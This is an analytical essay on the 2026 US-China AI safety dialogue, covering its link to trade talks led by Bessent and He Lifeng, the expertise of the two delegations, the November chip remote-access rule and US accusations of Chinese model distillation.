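China treats the Super Intelligence Dialogue as part of its economic and trade talks with the United States, even though the two countries' leaders gave it a separate name. On 24 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same briefing covered tariff cuts, the trade and investment boards, and an extension of the existing trade arrangement.

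Treasury Secretary Bessent is coordinating the AI dialogue largely because he was available. Asia Society explains that the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations Trump had told him to lead. The Treasury does not usually play a major role in AI policy, and Bessent has a small staff to coordinate the many agencies that want to take part.

Trade officials have some advantages in running a safety dialogue. They meet often, can reach both presidents, and hold talks involving money that neither side wants to lose. When China suspended eight kinds of contact after Pelosi's visit, economic talks were not among them. A safety dialogue run by the two defence ministries, or by envoys like those used for climate talks, would probably have stopped that week.

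But if the channel depends on trade relations for its protection, a breakdown in those relations could also end it. The current trade truce needs an extension by 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If the extension failed and the consultation mechanism stopped, the AI dialogue would lose its forum. Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions, a habit that Sheehan and the others want to keep out of the AI dialogue.

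The connection is even closer because Bessent, who offers to compare safety tests, leads the Treasury, which helped write November's restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, when it announced the restrictions, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing them. The law firm reads this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish.

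Making one person responsible for both safety talks and economic competition has some benefit. That person can at least schedule the two sensibly, and Chinese negotiators know that their American counterpart can speak for the hawks. But the arrangement makes it harder to believe that safety has nothing to do with economic competition.

The simplest fix would be to keep the trade officials as sponsors and let the testers work to their own schedule. Bessent and He Lifeng could approve a working group once, with named members and dates for the following year, and then leave it alone. If trade talks stopped, the technical sessions would go ahead unless someone cancelled them, whereas under the present arrangement they would lapse. Xiao suggests starting even smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

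### Who should be in the room

Accounts of the May 2024 Geneva meeting agree that the two delegations were mismatched, but disagree about the American team's expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American team, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, as technical experts. Asia Society says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" and that both governments relied on generalists. China's delegation was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department.

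Both descriptions are partly right. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, so they knew far more about AI than a regional diplomat would, but neither ran an office that tested models. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans concentrated on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese concentrated on American restrictions. Discussing either subject would not have required someone who tests models. Some of the Americans went home dissatisfied, and the channel ended after the change of president.

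Asia Society attributes such failures to what it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, decisions are made by people who can't evaluate a frontier model, and those who know most about testing have little power. It considers this a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. If a tester from the American office and one from Shanghai AI Laboratory agreed on a form for reporting results, neither could order a company to fill it in. Bessent and He could probably arrange that, but they could not tell whether the form contained the right questions.

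The Chinese bodies that might take part in a testing agreement have limited authority, and none of them can commit the People's Liberation Army. The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The commerce ministry has tools such as export controls, but the economic planning agency can overrule it on strategic technology.

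American testers have trouble staying in their jobs. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the testing office, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had previously worked at Anthropic. The US Navy could send officers to its talks with the Soviets who remembered meetings from years earlier, but an American AI delegation might have new members each time.

Xiao also uses the phrase "expertise-authority gap", but to mean that companies and universities have the knowledge while government officials have the power to act on it. Asia Society's account implies that a delegation needs a senior official alongside a government tester, and Xiao's implies that it also needs a way to hear from the laboratories, which know things about their newest models that no government tester does. Including company staff in the meetings could be a mistake, since a firm might use the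 session to learn about a competitor, but governments could consult them beforehand.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to pair authority with expertise. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of its top leadership and effectively Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society adds that he sits above the internet regulator and can pass assessments of AI threats quickly to China's top leaders. His presence would give the talks some protection, because other Chinese officials would hesitate to cancel his project. But it would also make a technical conversation almost impossible, unless he opened the meeting and then left the specialists to talk.

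For the American side, Asia Society suggests the National Nuclear Security Administration, an Energy Department agency that seldom comes up in these discussions. The agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Its staff know the subject and have practice in deciding what they can say about it. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence in Washington, but it is a poor choice for the first rounds because it is an intelligence service.

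### The autumn of 2026

Events since September have partly tested whether AI safety talks can survive a fight over AI. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", and made distillation the core of their strategy. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* cites an allegation by Anthropic that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

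The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This repeats the 2015 dispute, since that pledge also depended on what Beijing knew. Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry complained of smears and, at the same briefing, called for stronger cooperation on AI. Twelve days after the advisory, Bessent and He met in New York and their teams discussed AI.

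The November rule was more serious because it could slow China's laboratories. They cannot buy the best American chips, so several rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40 percent efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

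The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate that rented foreign data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all such access could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from six months to more than a year.

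Washington released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China said the rule violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported, and he welcomed the limits on remote access in the same interview.

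Five days after the summit, China extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing had a grievance about AI itself, and it could have retaliated just by letting the pause expire or by cancelling the dialogue, but it did neither. This counts against the view that any escalation over chips must end safety talks, and it supports McGuire's claim that the two can continue together.

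The AI dialogue's survival through the autumn is weaker evidence that the talks are separate, because China had its own reasons to stay calm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. Xi also has a party congress to prepare for in 2027, and a researcher at China's commerce ministry said that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. These are reasons to protect the whole relationship with Trump. The dialogue may have survived because it was part of the trade truce, in which case the autumn shows that linking AI talks to trade can be useful while relations are good.

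There was also very little to suspend, since no technical session on testing is known to have taken place. Cancelling talks that have barely begun sends a weak signal. A working group that American officials had come to depend on would be more tempting to suspend. VOA reports that Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

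The autumn also lacked the kind of shock that stopped earlier dialogues. Pelosi's visit and the balloon raised questions of territory and national pride, and the balloon involved American fighters. A chip rule, by contrast, gives companies time to adjust, and operators that already supply Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Friction has continued, however. On 30 November three American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused them of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

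Early 2027 should be more informative. The trade truce comes up for extension on 10 January, a new Congress is likely to press for stricter chip controls, and Chinese laboratories will feel the full effects of the November rule soon after. If the trade talks broke down and American and Chinese testers still met, that would be the first real evidence that the two governments had separated AI safety from the rest of their rivalry.
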